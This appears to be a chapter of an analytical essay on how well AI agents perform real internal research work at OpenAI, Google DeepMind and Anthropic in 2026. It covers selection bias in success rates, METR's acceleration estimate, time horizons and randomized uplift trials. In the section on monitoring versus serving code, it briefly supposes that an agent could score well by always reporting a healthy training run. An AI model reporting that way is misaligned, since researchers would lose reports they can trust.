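In every test described so far, someone chose the tasks. AI companies also have records of what their own researchers ask agents to do in an ordinary week, and nobody chose those tasks for being easy to grade. These records could show how agents perform on the work that benchmarks leave out. Figures from three companies became public in the fall of 2026, but the companies measured different things.

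### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

In November, OpenAI estimated that the share of delegated tasks its agents completed without human help had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

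OpenAI had described its method in a September post with results for January to July. The company used an AI agent to classify tasks as successes or failures, and grouped them by the estimated time a person would need. The tasks came from people across the research organization, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many were probably not research in the narrow sense.

The September success rates cover only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks when the classifier was uncertain. A repair to a broken data pipeline usually has a clear outcome, because the pipeline then works or it doesn't. Advice about which of two architectures to try next usually has no clear outcome. OpenAI therefore selected tasks for gradability, as benchmark builders do, but did so after the tasks were attempted rather than before.

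If OpenAI used the same rule in November, the effect on the 46% depends on how many tasks it left out. Let d be the share of tasks with a known outcome, and u the agents' success rate on the others. The overall success rate is

T = 0.46d + (1 − d)u

Since u could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall rate lies between 0.46d and 0.46d + (1 − d). If OpenAI could determine the outcome of 70% of the tasks (d = 0.7), the overall rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. A reader who knew d could at least work out these limits.

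Researchers also select tasks when they decide what to delegate to AI, and a task they never delegate can't count as a success or a failure. Anthropic's employees said in 2025 that they mostly delegated work they could easily check, and OpenAI's researchers may do the same.

The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year. It could come from better agents, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of one kind of task and 15% of another throughout the year. If researchers increased the first kind's share of delegated tasks from 18% to 69%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift is unlikely, and the mix may have moved in the other direction. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks,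 which would make the rise understate the agents' progress.

The September figures also include tasks in which a person intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had at least one intervention. A researcher might supply a missing file path, correct a misunderstanding, or tell the agent that its whole approach was wrong. Only the last clearly replaces the agent's judgment with a person's, but all three count equally as interventions.

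The best evidence about judgment in OpenAI's November report comes from interviews. According to The Rundown AI's summary, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. Interviewees can be wrong about where an idea came from, particularly after discussing it with an agent for days. Still, their accounts cover work for which OpenAI has no success rate, and suggest that the agents' contribution to ideas is growing.

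Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The measure doesn't require an outcome, so it can include judgment-heavy work, but it records only who did the work and not how well it turned out. It also weights tasks by human working time, so a ten-minute decision that determines a month of experiments counts for almost nothing. Claude itself provided some of the ratings used in the estimate.

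### Easy to test and still hard to do

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the second figure as a 75% failure rate on complex coding tasks.

Agents did better at monitoring than at serving code, the opposite of what one would expect if gradability determined how well they do. A program can check whether serving code produces the right output and measure how fast it runs. Monitoring partly depends on interpretation, since two researchers may disagree about whether a small jump in the loss is a warning or noise.

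Serving code may be difficult for other reasons. It has to work with a large existing system and particular hardware, and a change that makes it faster can use too much memory or alter the model's answers. An agent may also be unable to try its code under realistic traffic. Monitoring could be easy to get right because an agent can always report a healthy run. If nothing is wrong in 75% of checks, that agent will be right 75% of the time.

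The comparison counts against the view that AI does well wherever a program can check the answer. It is less relevant to the critics' main argument, which concerns work that never gets a score. If OpenAI again left out uncertain outcomes, both rates cover only tasks whose outcomes somebody could determine, just as METR's messy and tidy tasks were all gradable.

### Speed-ups at Google and Anthropic

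AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress, and its internal index of model capabilities rose at a steady rate.

The 88% can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates because Google counted code changes and OpenAI counted delegated tasks. A person who writes one sentence of guidance and a person who rewrites half the code both count as having helped. Code changes are also a poor record of research decisions, since a decision to abandon an experiment may leave no code behind.

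Anthropic let an outside group, METR, study the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

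The public part of the evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

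METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's model improvement. If the rate has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

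The index consists of benchmarks, so it measures progress on gradable tasks. Readers of news coverage could easily miss this limit. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but leaves out the words "well-specified tasks". Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) keeps the qualification and says it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work.

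But the work that produced these gains went beyond gradable tasks. People at Anthropic had to choose research directions, interpret results and decide what to include in each model, and any of those steps could have held the company back. A doubling on the index is therefore some evidence that the whole process of making models better at well-specified tasks sped up, including the parts that need judgment.

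People may have supplied most of that judgment. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they tried far more ideas. This fits the argument that agents can accelerate research while people keep making the main decisions. By Amdahl's law, research speed can double if agents greatly speed up a little more than half of the work.

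Employees felt a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week may still have to wait for computers to run it, and the result may be useless.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this material might speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which could have helped show whether judgment or computing power was limiting research. METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

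Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR accepted no payment, kept control of its conclusions and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. These are good reasons to trust METR, but readers still don't know what the redacted evidence was. Brinsa adds that the METR team was not unanimous about the twofold estimate.

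### Twelve minutes or six hours

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) finds a very large difference between an agent's time horizon on benchmarks and inside an AI company. The two should roughly match if benchmarks represent research work well. Naam is a science-fiction author and clean-energy investor who does not work for any of the companies he discusses.

He compared two sets of time horizons, both at an 80% success rate. For the first, he used models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks. For the second, he used OpenAI's and Google's data on how agents perform on real work inside the companies.

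| Benchmark-based horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate for the best models on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The estimate for the best models was 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Multiplying those by 33 and 41, respectively, gives benchmark-based horizons of a little over six hours for the companies' own models.

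Naam blames part of the gap on the need for automatic grading, which he says creates "a sort of selection bias" toward tidy tasks. He also lists objections to his comparison: the index might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the real tasks might be impossible.

The objection about Anthropic matters for the larger ratios, which compare the best models from any company with other companies' internal records. Comparing the same models removes about three quarters of the gap for both companies. The objection to the index applies even when the same models are compared, because Naam estimated the METR horizons from other benchmark scores, and an error in that conversion would change every ratio.

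Impossible tasks could matter a lot at an 80% success rate. A benchmark builder usually checks that somebody can complete a task, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't work, or describe it so badly that nobody could do it. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of eight hours on possible tasks, and a success rate that falls with task length as METR's formula predicts when β is 1.

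| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| 10% | 1 hour |
| 15% | 30 minutes |
| 20% or more | None at any length |

The agent is equally capable in every row. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, that alone could account for a fourfold gap.

Other differences could also together produce a large ratio, even if the tasks were equally gradable. Company researchers know their own code, so a task that takes one of them an hour might take an outsider five. The same work would then count as a much shorter task in the company's records than in a benchmark. Agents doing everyday work may also get less time and money than agents in an evaluation. If a researcher interrupts an agent to add a new request, a task the agent would have completed unaided may be recorded as a failure.

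Naam's second claim, which is more important for forecasts, is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. The choice of 80% seems to matter here too. OpenAI published success rates for two ranges of task length, which is enough to fit METR's formula roughly if the tasks are assumed to take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

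| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly grew. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's latest suite. On these numbers, agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones. This pattern would appear if a fairly constant share of tasks failed for reasons unrelated to their length, such as bad instructions.

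These horizons are rough because each curve passes through only two points, so a change of a few percentage points in one success rate would move the 80% horizon considerably. The changing mix of tasks also affects them. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's data are stronger evidence of a large gap in level than of a large gap in the rate of improvement.

### Randomizing the model instead of the task

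An experiment could avoid some of these problems by randomly deciding, for each task, whether a person may use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a larger one that August but decided the new data were unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so losing them would make it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had trouble measuring how long a task takes when a developer runs several agents at once.

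METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, used a different design. All participants used AI to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed them eight hours of active work. METR reported that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

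Nobody has to give up AI in this design, and participants can't choose tasks that suit their model. With enough participants, random assignment also makes it unlikely that the better researchers all received the better model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the model caused the difference than anything in OpenAI's or Google's records.

METR's result is also evidence about the kind of work that benchmarks already cover. METR needed one number to tell when a participant with Fable 5 had caught up, and it used the script's running time. The participants didn't have to decide whether the script was worth improving or whether a faster version would be good enough. The measurement also counts only active human time and leaves out waiting, so a project might not finish 1.8 times as soon.

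The design doesn't require an automatic grader. METR could randomly assign models to researchers who are planning a month of experiments, then ask experts to score the plans without knowing which model each researcher had used. Noisy scores would require more participants, in inverse proportion to the scores' reliability. If half of the variation in scores is subjective, as it was at NeurIPS, a trial with one reviewer per plan would need about twice as many participants to detect the same difference. That is feasible for a pilot, but the reviewers would be judging plans before anyone had carried them out, and early opinions of research ideas have predicted results poorly.

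### Explaining a failure on real work

When an agent fails at a real task, the failure may come from poor judgment, missing context, unreliability or the researcher's choice of task. A success rate does not separate these causes, even though they have different implications. Companies can give an agent more context fairly easily, whereas poor judgment might last through several generations of models.

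Missing context is the easiest to test for. An evaluator could give the same instructions and files to a skilled person who has just joined the company. If that person also fails, the task probably depended on something the researcher knew but didn't write down.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks would reveal unreliability. Suppose an agent succeeds at 46% of tasks. If each attempt at any task has an independent 46% chance of success, the agent will succeed twice in two attempts on about 21% of tasks. If it always succeeds at the same 46% and always fails at the rest, it will succeed twice on 46%. Real work rarely allows this comparison, because a researcher who has a working result has no reason to ask for it again. To make the comparison, a company would have to save some tasks, along with the code as it was at the time, and rerun them.

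To measure the effect of task choice, a company could draw a random sample of everything its researchers did in a week, including the tasks they didn't give to AI, and give agents a copy of each task. Many of these tasks would have no outcome that a program could find, so people would have to grade them, preferably the researchers who faced the same decision.

Judgment is harder to isolate because an evaluator identifies it partly by ruling out other explanations. OpenAI found that people often stepped in on longer tasks. It would help to read those interventions and sort them by whether the person supplied a fact, fixed a mistake or changed the direction of the work. If people changed the direction less often on tasks of the same kind, that would be evidence that the AI's judgment on real research was improving.

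OpenAI could also publish the tasks that its classifier marked as uncertain, or at least the number in each of the Epoch AI categories it already uses. The share of uncertain outcomes in each category would give a first estimate of how much delegated research work leaves no outcome to grade.
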